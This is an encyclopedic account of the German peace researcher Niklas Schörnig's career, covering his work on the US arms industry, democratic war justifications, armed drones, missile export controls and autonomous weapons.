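# Niklas Schörnig: career and work on military technology and arms control

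## Education, doctorate and posts in Frankfurt

Niklas Schörnig is a German political scientist and economist who studies military technology and how states might limit it. His subjects include armed drones, autonomous weapons, military artificial intelligence (AI) and, more recently, the use of AI to check whether states keep to arms control agreements. He works at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), where he was a doctoral candidate and has held a research post since 2005.

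PRIF is a foundation under public law, funded by the German federal government and the state of Hesse. It was founded in 1970 and in 2009 joined the Leibniz Association, a federation of German research institutes outside the universities. Its official name until 2023 was Leibniz-Institut Hessische Stiftung Friedens- und Konfliktforschung, which explains the abbreviation HSFK in older references to Schörnig's work. PRIF's press release *Technologien, die Erkenntnisse für die Sicherheitspolitik liefern* (2026) describes the institute's task as basic research on questions of peace and the transfer of practical results to politics and society. As of PRIF's *Forschung und Engagement für das Völkerrecht* (2025), the institute had five departments: international security, international institutions, transnational politics, conflicts within states, and local peace orders. It also has smaller research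 groups on particular subjects, one of which Schörnig co-heads.

### The terms of the field

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, intended to make war less likely or less destructive. It is more modest than disarmament, which means getting rid of the weapons. An arms control treaty can leave both sides heavily armed, as long as neither has reason to fear a surprise attack from the other.

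Verification means checking whether states keep to such an agreement, and it shapes what a treaty can limit. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 strategic nuclear warheads each. The treaty counted warheads by assigning a number to each type of missile and bomber, so the total could differ from the number actually carried. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Negotiators accepted this generous rule partly because bombers are slow and commanders can recall them, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack.

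That reasoning rests on crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis feels pressure to strike first or quickly. PRIF Blog's *Emerging Technologies* (2026) treats it as one of the main aims of arms control, to be achieved through slower decisions, better communication and the exchange of information. If a general believes the missiles will be lost unless they are launched within ten minutes, the crisis is unstable even if nobody wants a war.

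Technology is dual use when it has both civilian and military applications. During the Cold War, the defence industry drove most military innovation, but today, according to PRIF Blog, many of the technologies that matter most for weapons come from civilian firms. This complicates verification because an inspector can recognise a missile silo, but a computer chip or image-recognition software looks the same whether it ends up in a warehouse robot or a drone.

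Arms control has fared badly during Schörnig's career. According to PRIF Blog, it was "at best, in a coma" by 2026, with partial exceptions for the international bodies that monitor chemical weapons and nuclear material. The blog attributes this mainly to politics: American indifference after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Russian treaty violations in the 2010s and the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It treats the pace of innovation as a secondary complication. Schörnig entered the field through the study of government policy, which is where this account places the main causes.

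### A dissertation on the American arms industry

Berlin Science Week's *Niklas Schörnig*, a speaker's note from 2024, describes him as a political scientist and economist ("Politikwissenschaftler und Volkswirt"). His doctorate drew on both fields. He wrote it as a doctoral candidate at PRIF, on American defence-industrial policy during the 1990s, and Goethe University Frankfurt awarded it in 2005 with the highest grade, summa cum laude, according to a biography from the EUNPDC, the EU's consortium of research institutes on non-proliferation and disarmament.

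Nomos published the dissertation as volume 8 of its series "Internationale Beziehungen" (International Relations). The full title is *Theoretisch gut gerüstet? Die amerikanische Rüstungsindustriepolitik der 1990er Jahre aus IB-Perspektive*, or roughly "Theoretically well armed? American arms-industry policy in the 1990s from the perspective of International Relations". The title puns on *gerüstet*, which means both "armed" and "prepared", so the question applies to the theories as much as to the weapons makers.

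The events behind the book began with the end of the Cold War, which left the American arms industry with far more factories than its orders required. Between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, the Pentagon's spending on new equipment fell by about two-thirds after inflation. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy secretary of defence, told the heads of the leading firms over dinner that the department expected many of them to disappear and would not step in to prevent it. The Pentagon also let merging companies charge part of their restructuring costs to government contracts, arguing that leaner firms would later save taxpayers money. Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. According to a 2022 Defense Department report on competition in the industry, the number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence fell from 51 to five. The government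 did not support every merger, and in 1998 the Justice Department sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman. The firms abandoned the deal.

An economist would find it odd that the Pentagon helped its suppliers merge. It is by far the largest customer for American weapons, and a customer normally wants several suppliers bidding against each other. The Pentagon may have wanted to save money on idle factories, but there are other possible reasons, and they imply quite different views of how a government makes policy.

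Schörnig's question concerned exactly these reasons. He examined the motives and interests of the policy makers, as PRIF's *Theoretically Well Armed?*, the institute's notice of the book, puts it, and he did so against the background of three theories of international relations: neorealism, liberalism and constructivism. In their general form the three send a researcher to different places:

- Neorealism explains what states do by their position among other states. A neorealist would look for worries about American military strength relative to present or future rivals.
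- Liberalism, in the sense the word has in this discipline, starts from groups inside the state. The obvious suspects are the companies and their shareholders, along with members of Congress who have a factory in their district.
- Constructivism holds that ideas and norms shape what governments take their interests to be. A constructivist might ask when officials came to believe that a market should sort out the arms industry, and why that belief seemed natural in the 1990s.

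Any such comparison is difficult because one policy can fit all three theories. An official who lets two aircraft makers merge may be protecting national strength, favouring the firms and acting on a belief in markets at the same time. To tell the theories apart, a researcher needs cases where they predict different choices, or records of what the officials thought they were doing.

According to PRIF's one-line summary of the outcome, Schörnig concluded that the conventional interpretations need revising. The notice does not specify which interpretations he meant or which of the three theories came out best, so the finding should not be cited as support for any of them. The design does show that he used a question about weapons procurement, which economists and defence specialists usually handle, to test general theories of why states act as they do.

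Hartmut Küchle of the Bonn International Center for Conversion was studying the same mergers at the time, but he was concerned with German industry and jobs. In *Globalisierung in der Rüstungsindustrie*, Küchle (2003) compared the newly formed American industry with what he called a catching-up development in Europe. Five years after Schörnig's doctorate, an International Relations thesis at the London School of Economics returned to the subject. Gartzke (2010), in *The Boeing / McDonnell Douglas and EADS Mergers*, contrasted "ethnocentric" consolidation within one country with the "regiocentric" kind that produced the European group EADS. Both works treat American consolidation as one half of a transatlantic story, whereas Schörnig's book, judging by its title, covers only American policy.

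### Neorealism for students

Before finishing his doctorate, Schörnig wrote a chapter on neorealism, one of the dissertation's three theories, for the undergraduate textbook *Theorien der Internationalen Beziehungen*. Siegfried Schieder and Manuela Spindler edited the book, which first appeared in 2003 and later came out in English as *Theories of International Relations*. Each chapter explains a theory through the work of one leading theorist, then discusses variants and critics. Schörnig's chapter focuses on the American Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded neorealism.

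Waltz borrowed his model from microeconomics, which may have made it appealing to someone with Schörnig's training. Firms in a market create competition without intending to, and firms that ignore it suffer. Waltz thought that states face a similar pressure, because no authority stands above them and each must ensure its own survival. They all perform much the same tasks and differ mainly in how much power they have. His theory therefore uses the distribution of power among the strongest states to explain the large patterns of world politics, above all the tendency of states to build arms or seek allies against any state that threatens to dominate. Whether a government is democratic plays no part in the explanation.

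Neorealists tend to be sceptical about arms control because the other side may cheat or, even if it complies, may gain more from the agreement and could later turn that advantage into military strength. Verification addresses the fear of cheating but does very little about unequal gains, since a treaty can favour one side even when both comply.

The theory is also a poor fit for the dissertation's subject. Waltz insisted that it explained the results of states' dealings with each other and could not account for a single state's foreign policy, let alone its industrial policy. In a 1996 exchange with Waltz, the American political scientist Colin Elman replied that nothing in neorealism prevents scholars from deriving predictions about individual states. If Elman is right, Washington's treatment of its arms makers is a fair test of the theory, but on Waltz's view a failed prediction would count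 for little against it. The 1990s also make such a test difficult, because the United States had no rival of comparable strength and the theory allows for a wide range of policies when outside pressure is weak.

Schörnig's textbook chapter on neorealism shows that he understands Waltz's theory, but not that he accepts it. His later research suggests that he does not. His work with the PRIF scholars Harald Müller and Anna Geis on why democracies go to war starts from domestic institutions and public justifications, which neorealism leaves out.

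### Research posts and teaching since 2005

Schörnig moved from doctoral candidate to research fellow at PRIF in 2005, the year of his doctorate. The EUNPDC lists him as a "senior research fellow" from 2005 onwards, while PRIF's notice of the dissertation describes him as a "research assistant" and a member of the institute's board. "Research assistant" sounds more junior than the post probably was. It is a common literal translation of *wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter*, the German term for salaried academic staff without a professorship, who may be at very different career stages.

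He has taught regularly at Goethe University as a visiting lecturer since 2005, alongside his research post. According to an author's note on The Portobello Bookshop's website, he was a visiting professor there for "International Relations and Theories of Global World Order" in 2011/2012. He remained a PRIF researcher afterwards, and now also edits an EU-funded online course on arms control.

The same note, which accompanies a book he edited with the computer scientist Thomas Reinhold in 2022, describes him as head of a PRIF research group on Emerging Technology, Order and Stability (rETOS). Some later references repeat this, but it is out of date. In 2023 PRIF set up a group called Emerging Disruptive Technologies, a term for new technologies, such as AI and robotics, that may upset military balances. PRIF's *Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR)* names Schörnig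 and Christian Reuter, a professor in the computer science department at the Technical University of Darmstadt, as the group's leaders. The group's subject overlaps so heavily with that of rETOS that it looks like its successor, although PRIF presents it as newly founded within CNTR, a research network that the German Foreign Office finances.

Schörnig is a senior researcher at PRIF and co-head of the Emerging Disruptive Technologies group, and he still teaches regularly at Goethe University, according to his newest biography, which no longer mentions rETOS. The biography accompanies *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, a unit of the online course that he and Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich last revised in May 2026.

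When Schörnig went from sole head to co-head, he began working with a different mix of colleagues. Besides Reuter, the group's early members included Reinhold and Liska Suckau, who trained as both a mechanical engineer and a political scientist. This mix suits the group because its questions are partly technical. Political scientists can explain why two governments might want to limit autonomous weapons, but sensors and software determine whether an inspector could detect a breach.

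His declared interests have also changed. The older EUNPDC biography lists trends in warfare, military robotics, the military missions of Western democracies, and Australian foreign and security policy. The 2026 version still lists warfare but replaces the democracies and Australia with the use of emerging technologies for arms control. The older biography also records a 2012 prize for the best article in the German journal of international relations over the preceding years.

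## Why democracies fight and why they wanted drones, 2005–2017

Schörnig's main collaborators after his doctorate were Harald Müller, who then directed PRIF, and Anna Geis. They were working on a gap in one of the best-known findings in political science, the democratic peace. Democracies wage no wars, or almost none, against each other. According to Müller's *Der „demokratische Frieden“ und seine außenpolitischen Konsequenzen* (2008), this finding is fairly robust to changes in how researchers define democracy and war.

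The usual explanation goes back to Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1795 that citizens who must fight a war and pay for it will be very cautious about starting one. This caution should also keep democracies from attacking dictatorships, yet they do so fairly often. According to much of the research, democracies are no more peaceful overall than other states. They also differ greatly in how often they go to war. The United States and Britain fought in the Gulf in 1991, over Kosovo in 1999 and in Iraq in 2003, while Sweden sent combat troops to none of these wars.

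### Liberal reasons for war

Müller's answer was that the theory contains antinomies, meaning assumptions from which one can derive a conclusion and also its opposite. Geis, Müller and Schörnig (2010), in *Liberale Demokratien und Krieg*, applied the idea to the three standard explanations of the democratic peace:

- Citizens dislike the costs of war, but a government that can make a war cheap and safe weakens that objection.
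- Citizens believe in human rights, which is a reason not to kill foreigners and also a reason to attack a dictator who is massacring them.
- Democracies like to join international organisations, which help to settle disputes, but loyalty to an alliance can draw a country into a war it would never have started alone.

If this is right, liberal values limit what a government can justify but do not determine whether it fights. Geis and colleagues expected each country's idea of itself and its role in the world to explain the rest. They tested this on parliamentary debates in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Sweden and the United States before the three wars. None of the wars was a clear case of self-defence, so the governments had to explain why they wanted to fight.

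The team coded 781 speeches. They aimed for 50 chosen at random per country and war, and took every usable speech where a parliament had produced fewer. A speech counted only if the speaker took a clear position on sending the country's own armed forces. The period ended on the day the war began, because parliaments tend to rally behind troops already in action. Two people read each speech separately and marked which of 45 arguments it contained, and a third joined them in disputed cases.

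Some parliaments use more arguments per speech than others, so comparing raw percentages would be misleading. The team therefore divided the share of speakers who used an argument by the average share for all 45 arguments in that country and war. If the average argument appeared in 10 per cent of speeches, one that appeared in 30 per cent scored 3. They then averaged each argument's scores across the wars and added up the averages within seven broader groups, such as power, alliances, international law and the image of the enemy.

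The legal arguments changed from war to war, and so did the language about the enemy:

| Share of speakers, per cent | Gulf 1991 | Kosovo 1999 | Iraq 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters who said that international law covered the war | 46.4 | 19.7 | 25.4 |
| Supporters who said that the war would enforce international law | 70.6 | 16.1 | 41.5 |
| Opponents who disputed its legality | 26.6 | 46.6 | 48.1 |
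| Supporters who used a strong enemy image | 34.6 | 20.4 | 72.9 |

The UN Security Council had clearly authorised only the first of these wars. A quarter of the supporters in 2003 still claimed that the war was legal, which suggests that politicians felt they needed a legal justification even when it was weak.

Among supporters, 57.4 per cent wanted to send troops to the region to pressure the opponent. Geis and colleagues regard this as a slippery slope, since a government that has moved an army to the border loses face if it withdraws without achieving anything.

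The figures on casualties matter most for Schörnig's later work. Among supporters of war, 15 per cent treated the danger to their own soldiers as a valid objection, and only 6.1 per cent did so for the danger to enemy civilians. Opponents mentioned foreign civilians (31.4 per cent) more often than their own troops (25.2 per cent). Geis and colleagues interpret the supporters' figures as a hierarchy that places a country's own soldiers well above enemy civilians.

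The public did little to keep governments out of war. In ten of the 13 decisions to join a war, polls showed a majority in favour beforehand. The exceptions were Canada in 1991 and Britain and Australia in 2003.

### Australia and the limits of the method

Australia, a long-standing interest of Schörnig's, fought in both Gulf wars but not in Kosovo. The Howard government turned down cautious, informal requests from Washington and London over Kosovo and avoided a public debate. With Kosovo excluded, Australian speeches were most similar to British ones, with a correlation of 0.77.

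Australian politicians referred to national interest, national security and the lives of their own soldiers more often than most of their counterparts elsewhere. They appealed to international law about as often as average, but Geis and colleagues think they valued it for a different reason than the Swedes did. Many Australians see their region as unstable and think a middle-sized state is safer in a world with enforceable rules. An Australian politician can therefore support both international law and a war fought in its name without seeing a contradiction. Swedish speakers emphasized law, peaceful means and the enemy's civilians. Among the seven countries, American speakers used legal arguments least.

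A sceptic such as the American political scientist John Mearsheimer would say that such differences explain little because speeches are only lip service. Geis and colleagues reply that politicians pick arguments they expect to persuade their listeners, and that others will later hold them to what they said. This is a reasonable defence if the question is what a public will accept, but it is weaker as an account of why governments act, because a government that has already decided on war will choose arguments that justify it. The coders' agreement score in a trial run was also only 0.64, which the team called acceptable for such a long list of arguments.

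A harder problem is that all seven countries are democracies. Without speeches from autocracies, nobody can show that a reason for war is specific to democracies. Matthew Evangelista and Judith Reppy had questioned the whole approach in a 2008 chapter, "Much Ado About Democracy", and Müller and Schörnig answered them in the same book, which Schörnig co-edited. The 2010 article acknowledges the gap and argues from plausibility instead. For instance, it considers appeals to democratic procedure or to regime change unlikely in a dictatorship. It also reports that purely liberal justifications were rare. Most governments combined them with national interest and security, and Germany's debate on Kosovo was the main exception.

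The article appeared in the Zeitschrift für Internationale Beziehungen and probably won the journal's 2012 prize, which covered 2006 to 2011. The speeches were one part of a larger project that also examined decision-making, newspaper commentary and opinion polls. The project's full results appeared in *The Militant Face of Democracy* (2013), edited by Geis, Müller and Schörnig.

### Drones as a silver bullet

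If fear of casualties holds democracies back from war, a weapon that keeps soldiers out of danger should weaken that restraint. Schörnig made a first version of this argument in a 2010 PRIF report, *Robot Warriors*, and then developed it with Frank Sauer. In *Killer drones*, Sauer and Schörnig (2012) asked why democracies were leading the development of uncrewed systems (vehicles with no person aboard).

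Sauer and Schörnig started from the fact that 24 of the 34 countries that held medium or heavy drones in 2011 were democracies on a widely used index. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since more than half of the countries on that index were democracies, and rich countries are more likely both to be democratic and to be able to afford drones. Sauer and Schörnig accept that money plays a part but argue that it cannot be the whole explanation, because no defence budget is unlimited. When the US Army cancelled its fast, stealthy Comanche helicopter in 2004, it chose drones for reasons other than speed and stealth, since they were slower and easier to detect.

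The authors trace those reasons to three concerns of democratic governments. The most important is casualty aversion, a low tolerance for deaths among a country's own troops. A public will accept heavy losses when national survival is at stake, but in a "war of choice", such as a humanitarian intervention, support can collapse if soldiers die without visible progress. In a 2009 paper on the German army in Afghanistan, Schörnig had described the result as a casualty trap, where the government stops operations to avoid further deaths and so never completes the mission.

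Governments had tried to keep their soldiers safe by hiring private military companies, or by bombing from the air and leaving the ground fighting to local allies. Both approaches had mixed results. Cruise missiles also keep soldiers safe, but their large warheads kill bystanders, which conflicts with democracies' second concern, the laws of war. A drone can circle for hours, wait until a target is alone and fire a small missile. It can also fly low, whereas NATO pilots over Yugoslavia had to stay high to avoid Serbian fire, so they bombed less accurately.

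The third consideration is cost, since a drone needs no life-support system and its operator is cheaper to train than a fighter pilot. Drones thus seemed to offer politicians safety, legality and savings at once, which is what Sauer and Schörnig mean by a "silver bullet".

### Why the appeal misleads

Sauer and Schörnig then argue that drones will undermine each of these three considerations over time. The savings are doubtful because a single Predator or Reaper, the main American armed drones of the period, could need up to 170 people to launch, steer and repair it and handle its images. Much of the technology is also civilian, so rivals can copy it without paying for the early mistakes. China's first designs were copies, and by 2010 it was showing around 25 models at arms fairs.

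On casualties, they argue that an enemy who cannot reach the soldiers may attack civilians in the country that sent the drones, and that leaders may approve missions they would have refused if their own troops had been at risk. Their example is Libya in 2011, where the Obama administration maintained that it did not need authorisation from Congress, partly because no American ground troops were involved. But crewed aircraft did much of the bombing in Libya, so the example is better evidence about air power in general than about drones.

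Rudolf's *Killing by Drones*, a paper from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, gives better support, concluding that drones appear to have lowered the American threshold for killing individual suspects. He argues that the United States would have been unlikely to send teams to capture or kill many of the people it struck from the air in Yemen. This concerns single strikes, though, and it remains unproven that drones also lower the threshold for starting wars.

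The argument about norms is more philosophical. On one view, soldiers may kill because the enemy can shoot back. A drone operator on another continent does not face that risk, and it is unclear whether the operator becomes a lawful target on the way home from work. Sauer and Schörnig added that faster fighting would push armed forces towards weapon autonomy, in which machines select and engage targets without human intervention. They wanted democracies to debate the long-term effects of drones first and named arms control as one option, but they did not call for a ban.

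### How the argument has aged

Sauer and Schörnig's warning about copying has proved much more accurate than the view of some early critics that fears about the spread of armed drones were exaggerated. Lawfare's *The Foreign Policy Essay* argued that, besides the United States, only Israel, China and perhaps Iran had built their own advanced models, and that Russia was decades behind. *Uncrewed military systems*, a chapter of nonproliferation-elearning.eu's online course, estimates that more than 100 countries have developed or bought military drones and that around 40 had armed ones in the early 2020s.

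The claim that democracies have a special interest in drones has held up less well. In a 2017 article in the journal International Organization, Michael Horowitz and Matthew Fuhrmann argued that autocracies have their own incentives to acquire them. The war in Ukraine is stronger evidence against the claim. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Ukraine reported almost 5,500 Russian missiles and one-way attack drones between January and September 2024, more than 20 a day. Russia was accepting enormous losses among its soldiers at the same time, so fear of casualties can hardly explain its interest in drones. They are cheap enough to use in large numbers, which makes them attractive to any government at war.

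Sauer and Schörnig could fairly answer that they explained why democracies went first and expected others to follow. Germany is a harder case for them because it is a democracy that hesitated. In *Vom Ende her denken!*, Schörnig (2013) complained that the German debate on armed drones looked like a mock battle, since the decision had essentially been made and the purchase was only a matter of time. But the Bundestag did not approve missiles for the country's leased Heron TP drones until April 2022. One could have predicted this hesitation from the 2010 study, which found that German politicians argued about war quite differently from American ones. The 2012 article loses that difference because it treats democracies mostly as one group.

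### Keeping drones in the missile regime

Schörnig's next major paper on drones was about the rules for selling them. The United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement, in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They included drones because people at the time expected them to be another way of delivering such weapons. The regime now has 35 members.

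The strictest rules apply to Category I, which covers any missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kg, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, over at least 300 km. Members should start from a "strong presumption" against exporting such systems and approve sales only rarely. Category II includes drones that reach 300 km but carry less, and governments have much more freedom to license them.

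By the MTCR's thirtieth anniversary, some experts wanted it to drop drones and concentrate on rockets and cruise missiles. In *Preserve Past Achievements!*, Schörnig (2017) warned against weakening the regime before a new and broader one could replace it. His subtitle says that drones should stay "for the Time Being", so he was defending the MTCR as the best control available rather than as a good fit. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, raised a related worry in 2018, that if members relaxed the rules for drones because armies arm them with conventional explosives, the same reasoning could apply to conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles.

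From 2017, Washington nevertheless proposed looser rules to its partners, who decide by consensus. When they had not agreed by July 2020, it reinterpreted the rules for itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States treats selected Category I drones as Category II if they cannot fly faster than 800 km/h. The speed limit keeps most cruise missiles and fast jets under the old rule.

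The Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg and fly about 1,850 km, far above both thresholds, so until 2020 the United States treated it as Category I and American officials had to start from a presumption of refusing exports. Because it cruises at under 400 km/h, the new policy treats it as Category II for American exports, although the regime's own text still places it in Category I.

The Biden administration kept this policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further, announcing that it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews crewed fighter aircraft. CENJOWS's *The US Reinterpretation of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, a brief from an Indian defence think tank, warns that such steps could fragment a regime that depends on consensus. In August 2026 CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* reported that Washington wanted to strengthen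 drone exports again.

### Did the regime hand the market to China and Turkey?

The main objection to Schörnig's position is that the strict rule hurt American sellers without stopping the spread of drones. Horowitz (2017) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the MTCR was not substantially limiting that spread, and that exempting drones would help the regime concentrate on missiles. Project Ploughshares' *New export regime needed for drones* has figures that support this objection. By March 2020, 102 countries had military drones, and the number had grown by 58 per cent in a decade while the old rules were in force.

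Schörnig now accepts much of this in his course material. According to nonproliferation-elearning.eu, American restrictions gave China, which is outside the regime, an opening to sell drones worldwide, and Turkey built its own drone industry after failing to obtain American models.

The MTCR is less to blame than this account suggests. Turkey has been a member since 1997. Its best-known export, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kg, and China's widely sold CH-4 about 345 kg. Both payloads are below the 500 kg threshold, so the strict rule would not have stopped the United States from selling drones of similar size. The United States was also cautious for other reasons, including opposition in Congress to arming Turkey. The rule did restrict heavy drones such as the Reaper, so the complaint is partly right about those. American policy and the lack of a cheap American product better explain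 Turkey's success with lighter ones.

The same numbers are a problem for Schörnig, because a rule that misses the most popular armed drones can do little to contain them. This gap in coverage has since widened. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* finds that one-way attack drones are becoming more like short-range missiles. That supports his view that drones belong in a missile regime, but the best-known of these drones, the Iranian Shahed-136, carries a warhead of only about 50 kg.

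China has revised its own export controls. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reported that from 18 November 2026 exporters need a licence for certain drones, engines and autopilots, and that the commerce ministry cited non-proliferation among its reasons. These are national rules, which Beijing can change at will. Schörnig wanted a broader international regime in place before anyone weakened the MTCR. No such regime exists, and his course still describes the MTCR as the most relevant one for military drones.

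## Autonomous weapons and the speed of war, 2014–2026

From 2014, one of Schörnig's main subjects was who or what decides when a drone fires. Export rules such as the MTCR classify drones by payload and range and do not address this question. In a 2012 article, he and Sauer had already predicted that faster fighting would push armed forces towards weapon autonomy. He has since argued that speed is a danger in its own right, and that the campaign against "killer robots" has paid too little attention to it.

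### Autonomy and the targeting cycle

The UN talks use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which suggests a new class of weapon that states could ban as they banned landmines. Schörnig and Sauer prefer to ask what the machine does during an attack. The December 2025 version of their course divides an attack into five steps, known as the targeting cycle. For a drone hunting a tank, they might look like this:

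- Find: the drone searches an area and detects something that may be a vehicle.
- Fix: it establishes the exact position and checks that the object is a tank and not a tractor.
- Track: it keeps the tank in view as it moves.
- Select: a person or a program decides to attack this tank, and with which weapon.
- Engage: the weapon strikes.

Weapon autonomy means that the machine carries out the last two steps on its own. By this definition it is decades old. Since the late 1970s American warships have carried Phalanx, a gun that can detect incoming missiles and fire at them at up to 4,500 rounds a minute. No sailor could aim fast enough, and few people object, because the target is a missile. If a drone performs the same steps while searching a town for enemy fighters, it may encounter civilians who look like fighters, or fighters trying to surrender. A sensible rule therefore has to cover what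 the machine may attack, where and when.

In 2014 Schörnig still distinguished automated systems, which need a person to complete the task, from autonomous ones, which do not. The course uses the two words interchangeably, which makes it easier to discuss the common case in which software does most of the work and a person approves the result.

### How much the operator decides

Schörnig wrote about that case in a 2014 essay in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, a journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. Officers and politicians were assuring the public that a human would always make the decision to kill. Schörnig thought this was an illusion, or quickly becoming one.

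His argument starts with the volume of data. In 2011 a senior Pentagon official put the reconnaissance data from Afghanistan at 53 terabytes a day, far more than any staff could examine. Software therefore filters the material, ranks possible targets and proposes what to do about them. Operators see only what the filter has let through and can at best guess why the program proposes one option over another. People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, even when it looks implausible. This tendency, known as automation bias, gets worse as the operator's workload rises. A designer could build in a pause that makes the operator think, but a crew under missile attack may not have time for one.

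As an example of what can go wrong, Schörnig cites the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. He wrote that the ship's Aegis air-defence system had classified the plane as a fighter, and he left open whether the crew had approved the launch or merely failed to stop it. The US Navy's investigation found instead that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but that the crew, in the middle of a skirmish with Iranian boats, believed it was descending towards them, and that the captain authorised the missiles. The case is therefore better evidence of how time pressure affects people than of machine error, and a defender of automation could also cite it.

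The essay's other main argument concerns the radio link. A satellite signal takes at least a quarter to half a second each way, not counting human reaction time. This delay hardly matters over a country without air defences, but it could lead to the loss of the drone in a fight against modern jets. An enemy can also jam the link, which made the drones of the time fly home without finishing their mission. Some experts proposed that a pilot in a nearby aircraft should command the drones. Schörnig answered that the pilot would be overloaded, that the enemy could jam this link as well, and that the crewed aircraft would have less endurance than the drones and would attract fire. He concluded that armed forces would find it hard to do without full autonomy.

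Schörnig was right about the pressure towards autonomy but expected to see it in aircraft like the X-47B, a stealthy American jet drone that had landed itself on an aircraft carrier in 2013. According to Schörnig and Sauer, its successor is a tanker and reconnaissance aircraft. The push towards autonomy came instead from small, cheap drones in Ukraine. Reinhold (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security*, reports that both sides have fitted drones with software for navigation and, in some cases, rudimentary target identification. The reasons he gives include resistance to jamming, faster reactions and longer range.

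### The loop of acceleration

Schörnig generalized these observations in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military* (2018). Computers and networks speed up a battle, so commanders have less time to decide and more data to consider. To keep up, they hand more of the process to computers, which speeds up the battle again.

Suppose one navy needs ten minutes to answer a radar warning, and its rival installs software that lets it launch within two minutes of detection. The slower navy could lose ships before its officers have finished discussing the warning, so it automates too, and the rival loses the safety margin it had gained. Both navies wanted to keep their officers in the decision, but whichever did so alone would be too slow to defend itself.

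The 2014 essay cited the US Air Force's chief scientist, who warned in 2010 that adversaries might field highly autonomous systems without the thorough testing the United States required. Schörnig inferred that even a rumour of such shortcuts could lead a government to drop its own safeguards, in what he called a race to the bottom.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts a serious case for military autonomy, because a force that observes, decides and acts faster than its enemy gains an advantage. This is compatible with Schörnig's argument. The loop exists because speed benefits each side individually, and he objects to what happens when both sides pursue it.

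The American war with Iran in 2026 is the largest test so far of AI in targeting. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* (2026) reports more than 13,000 targets struck by 9 April, including 1,000 on the first day, and describes a system built to cut targeting decisions from days to seconds. This supports the claim that AI shortens decision time, but it does not show the whole loop, because nothing in the account suggests that Iranian automation forced the Americans to hurry. They seem to have chosen the pace because it let them hit more targets. A crisis between the United States and China would be a better test of the loop, and panellists at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence summit in Singapore, were already worried about such a crisis. According to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*, which summarises the discussion,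 deterrence assumes that leaders have time to check information and consult allies before they act.

### Surprises and manipulation

In 2018 Schörnig also worried that armed forces that depend on software become exposed to its faults. A system may behave unexpectedly in a crisis, when conditions are least like those in which its makers tested it, and an enemy may manipulate it. He noted that attackers had broken into systems once considered secure.

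The danger grows when two such systems meet. In 2014 Schörnig gave the example of two Amazon pricing programs that set their prices based on each other's and raised a book about flies to more than $23 million. A bookseller would have noticed the absurd price, but neither program had a rule for it. Opposing drones could escalate in a similar way, and the armed forces on each side would not know how the other's software worked. Schörnig and Sauer call the possible result a "flash war", an escalation too fast for people to interrupt. The evidence for this is still mostly analogy. The analogy is reasonable but limited, because a mispriced book harms nobody and the seller can easily correct the price.

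Better testing would reduce the risk, if armed forces had the means to do it. A Royal Australian Air Force briefing on the Iran war cites experts who warn that the Pentagon lacks the staff, test facilities and procedures to verify rapidly changing AI systems independently. This makes Schörnig's concern about reliability more pressing than in 2018 because, although the software has improved greatly, armed forces now use it in far more decisions.

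### Why the security case faded

Critics of autonomous weapons have made three kinds of argument. The legal argument is that a machine may be unable to tell civilians from combatants or to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. The ethical argument is that letting an algorithm kill a soldier violates the soldier's dignity by treating a person as a data point, even if the attack is lawful and no civilian is hurt. The security argument is that these weapons may fuel arms races, make crises less stable and lead to accidental war.

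In 2021 Schörnig and Christian Alwardt, a researcher in Hamburg, examined what had happened to security arguments in the debate over autonomous weapons. Their article, *A Necessary Step Back?*, noted that the scientists who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 had been concerned with international security as well as law. In 2010 a UN special rapporteur framed the issue as legal, ethical and moral. Human Rights Watch and other organisations then built a campaign on that basis, because similar arguments had helped win bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

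The campaign quickly got the subject onto the UN agenda. From 2014, states discussed it in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. But by 2021 only about 30 states supported a ban, and most of the leading military powers did not. Alwardt and Schörnig thought that legal and ethical arguments had convinced those who were open to them and would not persuade the rest.

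They wanted to restore the security case for three main reasons. It does not depend on an agreed definition of autonomy, since any system that speeds up war can be destabilising. It also covers software that never kills anyone directly, such as a program that reports enemy activity to a general. Above all, it appeals to a government's self-interest. A state that rejects every ethical objection still does not want to enter a war by accident, or to see its rivals and armed groups copy its weapons.

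Alwardt and Schörnig also found weaknesses in the other two cases. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons. The review should already rule out any autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the law, and the legal objection no longer applies to a weapon that passes. This argument is weaker in practice, because states review their own weapons, often in secret, and the United States has never ratified the protocol. On dignity, Alwardt and Schörnig pointed out that landmines also kill without a human decision at that moment, yet critics seldom object to them on this ground.

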